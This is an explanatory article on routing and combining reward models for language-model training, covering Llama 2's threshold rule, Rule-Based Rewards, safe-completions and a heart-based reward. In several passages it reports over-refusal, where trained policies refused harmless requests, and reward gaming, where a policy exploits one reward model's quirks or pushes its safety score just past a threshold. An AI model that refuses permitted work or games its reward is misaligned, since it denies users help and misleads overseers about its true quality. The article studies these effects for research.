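# Routing between domain-specific reward models when their preferences conflict

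## What reward models are and how two of them can disagree

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score estimating how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores to train language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many developers use several reward models at once, perhaps one for helpfulness, another for safety and a third for factual accuracy. Sometimes one reward model scores response A above response B while another scores B above A, and the system needs a way to decide which score counts. It may use a written rule, fixed weights, or a router, which is a component that decides from the input which reward models to use and how much weight to give each.

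Two reward models can disagree because one model's scores are wrong, or because their makers trained them on different standards of a good response. The reason for the disagreement determines what it means to choose one model over the other. Both causes come from how a reward model gets its scores.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Reward models are part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose standard form dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first take a base model, which can only continue a text, and fine-tune it on example conversations until it answers questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model, called the policy at this stage,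 write responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

The second step uses preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, one of which a labeller has marked as preferred. Developers collect data in this form because comparing two responses is usually easier than writing a good one. The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number.

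To get from comparisons to numbers, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at p1 / (p1 + p2). If we write each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative, the formula becomes

P(first preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

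The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that each response will be preferred half the time. If the first response scores 2 points higher, it should be preferred in about 88% of comparisons. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. This loss is 0.13 for a pair in which the preferred response leads by 2 points and 2.13 for one in which it trails by 2, so training adjusts the reward model mostly in response to the pairs it ranks wrongly.

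In the third step the developer adjusts the policy to maximise

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for different responses have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A policy that moves too far writes text unlike the text on which the reward model is accurate. It may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

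Their own contribution was a shortcut. The best policy under the penalised objective has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each response y and multiplies it by exp(r/β), up to a normalising factor that depends only on the prompt. Turned round, the same equation expresses the reward through the policy, as β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's, plus a term for the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, with no separate reward model to fit:

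DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the other response, π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model. Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.626.

The online version of DPO still uses a reward model. The policy writes new responses during training, the reward model marks one response in each pair as preferred, and the policy learns from that label. Routing between reward models then means choosing which one labels each pair.

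### Two scores without a common scale

The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the gap r1 − r2, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes none of the predictions. The amount added can also differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only in this way predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. The lack of a fixed zero point is therefore harmless for a developer with one reward model.

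When two reward models are combined, adding a constant to one model's scores can change which response wins. Suppose that response A scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and response B scores 1 for helpfulness and 1.5 for safety. A cautious developer judges each response by the lower of its two scores, so B wins by 1 to 0. Now add 5 to both safety scores, which leaves the safety model's predictions about its own labellers unchanged. The lower scores are now 3 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. A plain sum avoids this problem because it favours A both before and after the shift. But any non-linear rule, such as a minimum or a threshold, depends on a constant that the training data never fixed, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that routing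 and safety gating need an extra calibration step to convert raw scores into probabilities.

Equal score differences from two reward models also may not matter equally. A 2-point lead in the helpfulness model means that the higher-scoring response should win 88% of helpfulness comparisons, and a 2-point lead in the safety model means the same for safety comparisons. Neither dataset shows that the two leads are equally important, so anyone who adds them up is making that judgement themselves.

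Turning several scores into one number is called scalarisation, and its simplest form is a weighted sum, for example 0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × safety. Wang and colleagues give an example in which one response has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer on each of two properties, while another has a 99% chance on the first and only 45% on the second. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores add up to the same total, so training does not favour the balanced response over the lopsided one. Wang and colleagues instead subtract the reference answer's score for each property, apply log σ to each result, and then add. If judgements of the separate properties are independent, this sum is the log of the probability that a response beats the reference on all of them. In the example, that probability is about 1.8 times as high for the balanced response, so training now favours it.

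The remedy also supplies the missing zero point, but someone has to pick the reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used a score that only the top 15% of the starting model's responses exceed. These choices are sensible, but others would have given different trade-offs.

Even with a good common scale, reward scores don't always determine which policy to choose. Suppose policy A scores 80 for helpfulness and 60 for safety, policy B scores 70 and 75, and policy C scores 65 and 70. C can be ruled out because B scores higher on both. A and B lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no reward can rise without another falling. Choosing B over A gains 15 points of safety but loses 10 of helpfulness, and neither reward model gives a developer a way to decide whether to make that trade.

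### Errors and values

Two reward models have an error disagreement when they differ because at least one is wrong by a standard both are meant to follow. For example, two reward models that are both meant to reward correct proofs might score an algebra proof that divides by a quantity that may be zero. If the first ranks this proof above a sound but clumsier one, and the second ranks it below, the first is wrong.

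A user might ask how much more than the packet dose of a common painkiller a person can take before it damages the liver. One response gives the figure and the warning signs. The other tells the user to keep to the packet dose and ask a pharmacist. Neither contains a false statement. A helpfulness model scores the first response higher and a safety model scores the second higher, and each score is consistent with the judgments of that model's labellers. This is a value disagreement, meaning that the two models apply different standards and each is right by its own.

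The distinction matters when developers test a reward model by holding back some labelled pairs from training and counting how often it picks the response labelled as better. For the proof, this test is enough to show whether the model picks correctly, because the label can rest on a check that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. For the painkiller question, the label records which standard the labellers used, so 95% agreement shows that the model closely follows that standard but isn't evidence that the standard is right.

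Benchmarks mix the two sorts of label under one heading, "accuracy". One example is RM-Bench, a set of 1,327 prompts that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes. For its 757 coding and maths prompts, the labels come from unit tests and known answers. For its 441 safety prompts, they come from a fixed view that harmful requests should be refused and that requests that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, should be answered. Most people would accept that example, but labellers split on a pair reported in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which the user wants ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government, and one response refuses while the other answers enthusiastically.

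Zhang and colleagues measured how often people disagree about which response is better, using the individual labels from two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair. Setting aside ties and slight preferences, labellers disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the sampled cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in a response, such as invented facts, played a part in only 14% and 24%. The sorting required judgement, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they repeated it independently. The categories also overlap, since two people may both notice a mistake but differ on how much it spoils the answer. Still, the researchers attributed more than 75% of the disagreements to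 causes such as taste and unclear prompts, which leaves carelessness as a minor cause.

Evidence from a neighbouring field supports them. HateXplain is a collection of social-media posts in which annotators not only chose a label for each post but highlighted the words that justified it. If disagreement came from misreading, annotators who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared the highlights on posts where annotators disagreed over whether the text was hateful or merely offensive. On a scale where 1 means identical words, the overlap averaged 0.586 between annotators who chose different labels and 0.568 between those who chose the same one. Annotators had mostly seen the same evidence and set the threshold in different places. (Two people can of course highlight the same phrase and only one of them catch the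 irony, so this does not exclude error altogether.)

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) observes that the usual pipeline assumes that when annotators disagree, pooling their answers recovers one true signal. It also raises the possibility that some annotators have no real preference and mark a response only because the form requires it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work on social choice, the theory of collective decisions, that treats pooling itself as a normative choice.

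A reward model's output also doesn't show whether a question is contested. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority label and found that the models favoured one response about as decisively on divisive pairs as on pairs where the labellers agreed. Training on every individual label instead did not fix this. So when two reward models strongly favour opposite responses, the strength of their preferences is a poor guide to whether one of them is wrong or both are right by their own standards.

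Some developers separate the two kinds of question when they collect the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tag each preference pair with how objective and how controversial it is. Their labellers must check factual claims with a search engine and have code executed before judging it, which makes errors rarer. For a controversial pair, they follow a guideline written for that pair, which sets the standard for judging it.

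### Why developers use more than one

Evidence suggests that no single reward model is best at everything, so error disagreements can't be resolved by always using the same one. Meta found that Llama 2's helpfulness and safety reward models each did best in their own domain, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern across many more models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, leads in only two of the six.

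| Domain | Source of the labels | Best score among the top models | Score of the overall leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models that must agree | 87.2 (LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b) | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | A program that tests the constraint | 66.3 (overall leader) | 66.3 |
| Maths | Majority vote, then a manual check | 89.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 77.6 |
| Safety | Written rubrics and human annotation | 96.9 (Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2) | 96.7 |
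| Focus (staying on topic) | Rejected responses written to miss the point | 98.4 (overall leader) | 98.4 |
| Ties (several equally good answers) | Manual check | 90.6 (LMUnit-llama3.1-70b) | 81.2 |

Some of these leads are trivial. The gap in safety is about one prompt out of 450. But Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by 12 points in maths and trails by 18 in Focus, where it scores only 80.5, so a developer who had to choose one of the two models would lose a good deal in one of those domains. Malik and colleagues also deliberately kept the safety part of the benchmark conservative where users may disagree about what a model should do, so scores near 97 are weak evidence of how well the models judge questions like the one on painkillers.

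A reward model's strengths can be traced to its training data and the language model it is built on. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, one collection of preference data helped most with focus and safety, and another helped most with factuality. In maths, the underlying language model mattered more than the data, and small reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat ones ten times their size built on Llama. But combining the two collections gave a better average than either alone, and Liu and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter reward model outperformed every earlier open one on seven benchmarks. One could fairly conclude that reward models specialise because of poor data and will stop as the data improves.

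I̶t may be in part, though more recent results suggest that gains in one domain can still come at the expense of another.

*VERA* (2026) describes a method for training language models as judges. The method improved scores in five of the six domains of RewardBench 2, but accuracy in the sixth, Safety, fell from 81.43% to 50.36% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 81.09% to 57.29% for one with 14 billion. The training data had no dedicated safety component.

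Individual taste is even harder to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models predict what suits a particular user, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, scores no higher than 76% in any domain. The top overall model on RewardBench 2 does worse on this test than the older internlm2-7b-reward in two of the three domains. Better data may well reduce the disagreements between reward models that are caused by error, but it will not remove those caused by differing values, because a single reward model that fit every user's standard would have to give the same response two different scores.

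Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, give two further reasons to keep a pool of reward models: a policy trained against only one can learn to exploit its quirks, and a very large general-purpose judge costs too much to consult throughout training. Lambert reports that several laboratories in 2026 also train separate policies for different domains and then distil them into one final model, using nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4.

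In systems that divide work among parts, each part is called an expert. Here, an expert can be a scoring head, a reward model or an adapter, which is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while its main weights stay fixed. A developer can keep one language model and attach one adapter for cautious medical answers and another for playful fiction. A router chooses which experts to use. It might pick a single expert, such as the maths reward model in a pool of five, to judge a pair of geometry answers. A gate is a router that gives every expert a weight instead, perhaps 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness on a question about medication, and the reverse on a question about web design.

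Wu and Lu define their router as a function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns one reward model from the pool. Because only that model scores the pair, the compute needed for scoring doesn't grow with the pool, as it would if every model voted. The router is meant to choose the reward model whose label for that pair is most reliable. For the two algebra proofs, "most reliable" is well defined, and labelled data can show how often the router chooses correctly. For the painkiller question, a router can learn which model is "most reliable" only from labels that already favour either the frank answer or the guarded one.

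## Llama 2 and OpenAI's safe-completions: a written rule joins helpfulness and safety

The simplest way to settle a disagreement between two reward models is to write down in advance which score counts. Meta did this in 2023 for Llama 2-Chat, its family of openly released chat models. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used a short formula to choose between the two scores for every response. OpenAI has since published two other formulas for helpfulness and safety, one that adds scores and one that multiplies them.

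### Llama 2's two reward models

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's annotators wrote prompts and compared pairs of responses, following separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. For helpfulness, they judged how well a response did what the user wanted. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad answer and picked the response that better followed Meta's guidelines. A response with clear instructions for making a bomb could therefore be preferred for helpfulness but rejected for safety.

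Meta trained the two reward models on overlapping data. The helpfulness model's data included safety comparisons and public datasets. About 10% of the safety model's data was helpfulness data, which made the safety model more accurate on pairs where both responses were safe. The table gives both models' accuracy on held-out pairs from each collection, where guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Safety pairs, all | Safety pairs, one response significantly better | Helpfulness pairs, all | Helpfulness pairs, one response significantly better |
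|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5 | 94.3 | 56.2 | 64.6 |
| Helpfulness | 62.8 | 89.9 | 63.2 | 80.7 |

The overall figures are low because annotators saw little difference between the responses in many pairs. Using the wrong reward model lowers accuracy much more on helpfulness pairs than on safety pairs. The safety model is 16 points behind on helpfulness pairs with a clear winner, while the helpfulness model is less than 2 points behind on safety pairs.

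Touvron and colleagues suggest that a single reward model for helpfulness and safety would have to judge the response and also tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones. Using two models makes each job easier, but something else must then identify the risky prompts. Llama 2 used a tag on the prompt to do this.

The Llama 2 paper's appendix gives two examples where the helpfulness and safety reward models disagree. In the first, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works and how its masterminds set it up, and the response explains this step by step. The helpfulness model scores the response 0.98 and the safety model scores it 0.21. In the second, a user wants to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, and the response refuses to help. The refusal scores 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

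### The rule and its threshold

Meta's rule for combining the scores was:

- reward = safety score, if the prompt has a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15;
- reward = helpfulness score, otherwise.

The function σ has already mapped both scores to between 0 and 1. The logit, ln(R / (1 − R)), reverses this, turning 0.15 into −1.73 and 0.98 into 3.89. Meta then whitened the results, which usually means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This kept training stable and the rewards in proportion to the KL penalty. Meta used the rule in PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm it added after the fourth of its five rounds of training. In earlier rounds, it had sampled several responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one.

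Tagging the prompt lowers the Ponzi answer's reward from 0.98 to 0.21. The reward is 0.98 without the tag because the answer's safety score, 0.21, is above the threshold.

Touvron and colleagues report that the threshold of 0.15 has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set. This means that 89% of the responses that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it.

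The 0.89 precision figure comes from prompts that annotators wrote to provoke unsafe answers. Such prompts would probably be tagged, and the threshold changes nothing on a tagged prompt because the safety score is used anyway. The threshold matters only on untagged prompts, where unsafe responses should be much rarer. In Meta's safety data, both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs and one was unsafe in another 18%, so about 44% of all responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe responses. If it made mistakes at the same rate on untagged prompts, and 1 in 100 responses there was unsafe, about nine in ten flags would be false alarms. The safety model may well do better than this on harmless prompts, but 0.89 is too high an estimate of the threshold's precision on untagged prompts.

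### How an unsafe response can win

On an untagged prompt, the rule can give an unsafe response a higher reward than a safe one. Suppose response A has a safety score of 0.10, which is below the threshold, so its reward is its safety score, 0.10. Response B has a safety score of 0.90, which passes the threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness score, 0.05. The logit turns the two rewards into −2.20 and −2.94, and whitening shifts and rescales them together, so neither step changes the order.

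The rule compares a safety score with a helpfulness score as though they were on the same scale, but Bradley–Terry training does not put them on one. Touvron and colleagues did find that both reward models' scores generally tracked the ratings three annotators gave responses on a seven-point scale. This supports using either score to rank responses, but not weighing one against the other.

The inversion occurs only when a safe response has a helpfulness score below 0.15, as a needless refusal might, so it probably affected few comparisons. The jump in reward at the threshold could matter more often. If a response has a helpfulness score of 0.98 and its safety score rises from 0.14 to 0.16, its reward rises from 0.14 to 0.98. Further gains in safety don't change the reward, so a policy trained on untagged prompts has a strong incentive to get its safety score just past 0.15 but none to raise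 it further.

Meta could have removed the inversion by ranking every flagged response below every unflagged one, but then a good answer flagged by mistake would have ranked below a useless refusal.

### Rule-Based Rewards: adding a score for written rules

As Meta added safety data to Llama 2's training, the model refused more harmless requests. It refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

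OpenAI ran into a more extreme version of this problem in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The team first trained a reward model on human safety comparisons, and the resulting policy refused every harmless request in their test set. They traced this to their instructions to annotators, which asked for varied responses without specifying how many should be needless refusals. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal marked as bad, so the data contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but this imbalance was enough to cause the refusals.

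Their alternative starts from a written policy that sorts requests into three groups. The model should refuse some briefly, decline others with more care (for instance when a user talks about self-harm), and comply with the rest. For each group, the researchers wrote true-or-false propositions about the response, such as "contains a short apology", "uses judgmental language" or "provides a response to at least some part of the request". They also wrote rules that rank combinations of these propositions. For a request the model should refuse, a short apology with a plain refusal is ideal, a refusal that lectures the user is worse, and an answer with the forbidden content is worst.

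During training, a language model reads each response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is

total = helpful-only reward + w1 × φ1 + w2 × φ2 + … ,

where the φ are mostly these probabilities and the w are weights. The helpful-only reward comes from an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons with no unsafe requests. There are about 20 terms for each group of requests.

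To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of differing quality for each of 6,700 prompts and ranked them by the written rules. They then minimised a loss that is zero only when the better response in each pair has a total reward at least 1 point higher. If the helpful-only model gives 2.0 to a set of forbidden instructions and 0.5 to a short refusal, the rule-based part must favour the refusal by at least 2.5. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

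This deals with the scale problem in a way that Llama 2's rule does not. The researchers fit the weights to correct the helpful-only reward model's rankings, so the weights are in that model's units. Someone has still decided which response should win, but in rules that others can read. The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for one with forbidden content, and then multiplying them all by 10. Hand-set weights generally produced more needless refusals than fitted ones, though they could also make the model safer.

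The main comparison used three policies of about GPT-4's size. Members of the research team judged the policies' responses without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only data | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human safety data added | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

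(The middle row uses a corrected version of the human data, after the researchers had added more examples of bad refusals.)

F1 averages safety and compliance with equal weight and falls sharply if either is low. Rule-Based Rewards had the highest F1, but a developer who cared mainly about safety would have picked the model trained on human data, which produced no unsafe responses. That model was also safer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It avoided unsafe content 99.8% of the time, against 96.0% for Rule-Based Rewards and 69.3% for the helpful-only model. The judges in the main comparison knew OpenAI's policy well and applied it, so their figures measure how closely each model follows that policy.

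### Safe-completions: multiplying the scores

If a reward adds helpfulness and safety scores together, a high enough helpfulness score can make up for any fixed safety penalty. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that combines the two differently, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.

The OpenAI researchers who proposed safe-completions objected to training models to choose between complying and refusing based on the prompt. They asked o3, a model trained this way, for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. o3 answered in full when they worded the request as a technical exercise, but refused in one line when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

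Under safe-completions, OpenAI grades what the response contains. The model first learns from examples to answer fully, to give only general guidance, or to refuse and suggest something else. Reinforcement learning then uses two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully follows the written policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for minor or borderline ones. The helpfulness score h is high if the response does what the user asked, but also if it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives. The reward is

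r = h × s.

The table compares this with a plain sum, using invented scores for four responses to a request that the policy restricts.

| Response | h | s | h + s | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| General overview with one restricted detail | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with safety advice and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

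Both formulas favour the last response. The sum ranks the complete instructions above the overview because their extra helpfulness outweighs the loss of all safety, while the product gives them a reward of zero. Another 0.1 of helpfulness always raises the sum by 0.1, but it raises the product by 0.1 × s, or 0.06 for the overview and zero for the complete instructions.

But a product can be less cautious than a sum. Here the product ranks the overview above the bare refusal, while the sum does the opposite. The product's ranking also depends on the grader. If the grader had lowered the overview's safety score to 0.3 because of the restricted detail, the overview would have earned 0.09 and ranked below the bare refusal.

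Multiplying the two scores does not by itself fix the inversion in Llama 2's rule. Response B, with a safety score of 0.90 and a helpfulness score of 0.05, would earn 0.045. Response A, with a safety score of 0.10, would beat it if A's helpfulness score were above 0.45. Safe-completions make this less likely because a definite violation should score exactly zero and a well-explained refusal can earn a good helpfulness score.

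Multiplying the scores also gives helpfulness and safety equal weight. Since log(h × s) = log h + log s, halving the safety score lowers the product exactly as much as halving the helpfulness score. The log-sigmoid sum that Wang and colleagues proposed is also the log of a product. OpenAI could as easily have used h × s², which would penalize unsafe content more.

### The evidence against refusal training

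Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completions with refusal training in a controlled experiment, using two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This second comparison is closer to real use but harder to interpret, because the two models differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use (where the user's purpose is unclear).

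In the controlled experiment, safe-completions made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safe responses also became more helpful, by a small amount for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than 1 point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three types of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

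The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts needs careful interpretation. The grading scale gives the lowest mark to a bare refusal, a higher mark to a refusal with safety education, and a still higher mark to a reply with suitable alternatives. The new training also rewards safety education and suitable alternatives, so a model trained this way should score higher almost by design.

Human reviewers provide a more independent check because they never saw OpenAI's policy on what was safe. Three to five of them compared the responses to each of 2,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%; the rest were ties. For GPT-5 Thinking and o3, the safety figures were 90% and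 85%, and the helpfulness figures were 56% and 32%.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completions were slightly less safe in one case, malicious requests for help with illegal acts. Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably less harmful, which is consistent with their grading of unsafe responses by severity. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

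Neither comparison isolates the effect of multiplying the scores. The safe-completion models also learned from different examples in the first stage, and a new grader credited helpful refusals. Adding the scores might have worked nearly as well with the same examples and graders. The results support the method as a whole but give a developer little help in choosing between h × s and some other formula.

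### Assigning the reward by dataset

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) at Amazon and the University of Illinois applied the idea to search agents, which are language models that look things up before answering. They found that these agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same model without search, and up to three times as often after training for correct answers alone. For example, a model might search for court cases about kidnapping for a harmless purpose, then repeat the operational details it found.

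Their training data mixes ordinary questions that have known answers with harmful requests. The source of the prompt determines the reward:

- for an ordinary question, 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't;
- for a harmful request, a negative number if the response is unsafe, and otherwise a helpfulness grade from 1 to 4.

On harmful requests, the agent also gets a bonus for each safe search query and a penalty for each unsafe one. This description omits two smaller terms, a penalty for badly formatted output and a multiplier on the whole safety reward.

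With this arrangement, each response receives only one of the two rewards, so they can never disagree about it. The dataset determines which reward applies, as the tag does in Llama 2, but there is no 0.15 threshold to override that choice. A correct answer to an ordinary question therefore receives the full reward whatever else the response contains. The multiplier and the mix of data now determine the trade-off, because both rewards still train the same policy and the larger or more frequent one will change it more.

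The reward for harmful requests fixes one weakness of the plain product. A bare refusal earns at least 1 and an unsafe response earns less than zero, so the unsafe response always scores lower, leaving aside the search queries. Zhan and colleagues report that the method cut harmful output from a 7-billion-parameter model by more than 90% on three test sets, while the model's accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to that of an agent trained for accuracy alone.

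### OpenAI's models since GPT-5

OpenAI stated in its GPT-5 system card that all the GPT-5 models use safe-completions, according to the clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has since used the name differently, with "safe completion rate" meaning the share of test cases in which the model's response and actions break no safety policy. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) called a very similar measure "not_unsafe". A high safe completion rate doesn't show that OpenAI multiplied two scores in training, because a model that refused everything would also score well. OpenAI therefore also plots safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests, and it found that GPT-6 Astra improved on both.

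Safety and helpfulness don't always improve together. On biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe content in 94.3% of the most severe cases, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. On benign prompts, it avoided needless refusals 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7%. OpenAI described this as a slight regression in safety and a meaningful reduction in over-refusal.

The standard for a safe response now also varies with the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter limits on some topics to users who appear to be under 18, and to respond more conservatively to users flagged as possibly high-risk. Separate classifiers also check GPT-5.6's output as it is generated and can block it, so some safety decisions happen after training and don't depend on a reward.

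### What a written rule leaves out

Meta published Llama 2's formula and threshold, so critics can dispute them. Anyone with the two scores can also check a decision by hand and see what would change it. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, the reward for the Ponzi answer on an untagged prompt would have been 0.21 instead of 0.98.

The tags are harder to argue about because Touvron and colleagues, when they define the rule, write only that they tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. Their risk categories include medical advice, so the question about exceeding the packet dose of a painkiller might well have had a tag. If so, only the safety score would have counted, and the guarded answer would have won. Without a tag, the frank answer would have won as long as its safety score was at least 0.15. The decision to tag the prompt, whether made by a person or a classifier, therefore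 settles the value disagreement.

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards used automatic labels to decide which set of propositions applied to each prompt, but Mu and colleagues found that people disagreed with 15% of the "comply" labels and 10% of the "refuse" labels. A wrong label can reverse what counts as a good response. Safe-completions depend less on the prompt but still use it. Each prompt has a safety category with its own policy, and a user who states an intention to cause harm should get a refusal even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

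The formulas also show little about how reliable their input scores are. For Rule-Based Rewards, the researchers checked their graders against 518 responses they labelled themselves. The largest grader judged the propositions correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%, but the formula is the same with either. In safe-completions, any safety score between 0 and 1 depends on how a grader turns a written policy into a number, and the invented scores above show that a change from 0.6 to 0.3 can decide which response wins.

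Some value judgements enter even earlier. Meta excluded from its safety data every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that people would also prefer the safer response. Some of those choices were surely mistakes. But in other cases the annotator may have thought the helpful answer was worth the risk, and the safety reward model never learned from those choices. OpenAI's researchers assume that the "relevant stakeholders" have deliberated and agreed on a policy before anyone writes a proposition, and they treat how to design a good policy as outside the scope of their paper.

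## Meta AI and GPT-4o: user approval added as a further reward

The written rules for Llama 2 and safe-completions combine scores based on trained annotators' judgments or a company policy. Chatbot users also show what they like by pressing a thumbs-up button or attaching a heart to a reply. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each reported training a model with a reward based on such reactions, added to the rewards they already used. Meta tried three weights for the new reward and published the results. OpenAI released its version in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days.

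### A reward model trained on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on these hearts, arguing that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities.

The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly associated with users returning. New users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The researchers controlled for first-day usage, but someone who already likes the chatbot may both leave more hearts and return more often.

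The Love model estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a million conversations, each labelled 1 if the last reply had a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about 1 message in 1,000 gets a heart, so they oversampled the conversations labelled 1 until these made up 10% of the data.

These labels don't come in preference pairs, so the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't apply. Training instead lowers −log p for a reply with a heart and −log(1 − p) for a reply without one, where p is the predicted probability of a heart. Without pairs, it is harder to tell what earned the heart, because the user may have been in a good mood before the last reply. The researchers tested the approach on a public preference dataset by keeping one response from each pair, and accuracy dropped by only 3%. But those labels came from annotators who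 had compared two responses to the same prompt, so a user's mood could not have affected them.

On later conversations, the Love model scored replies with a heart above replies without one 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions. This is good evidence that the score can compare ordinary models. It is weaker evidence that the score stays accurate once a model is trained to raise it, because Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts.

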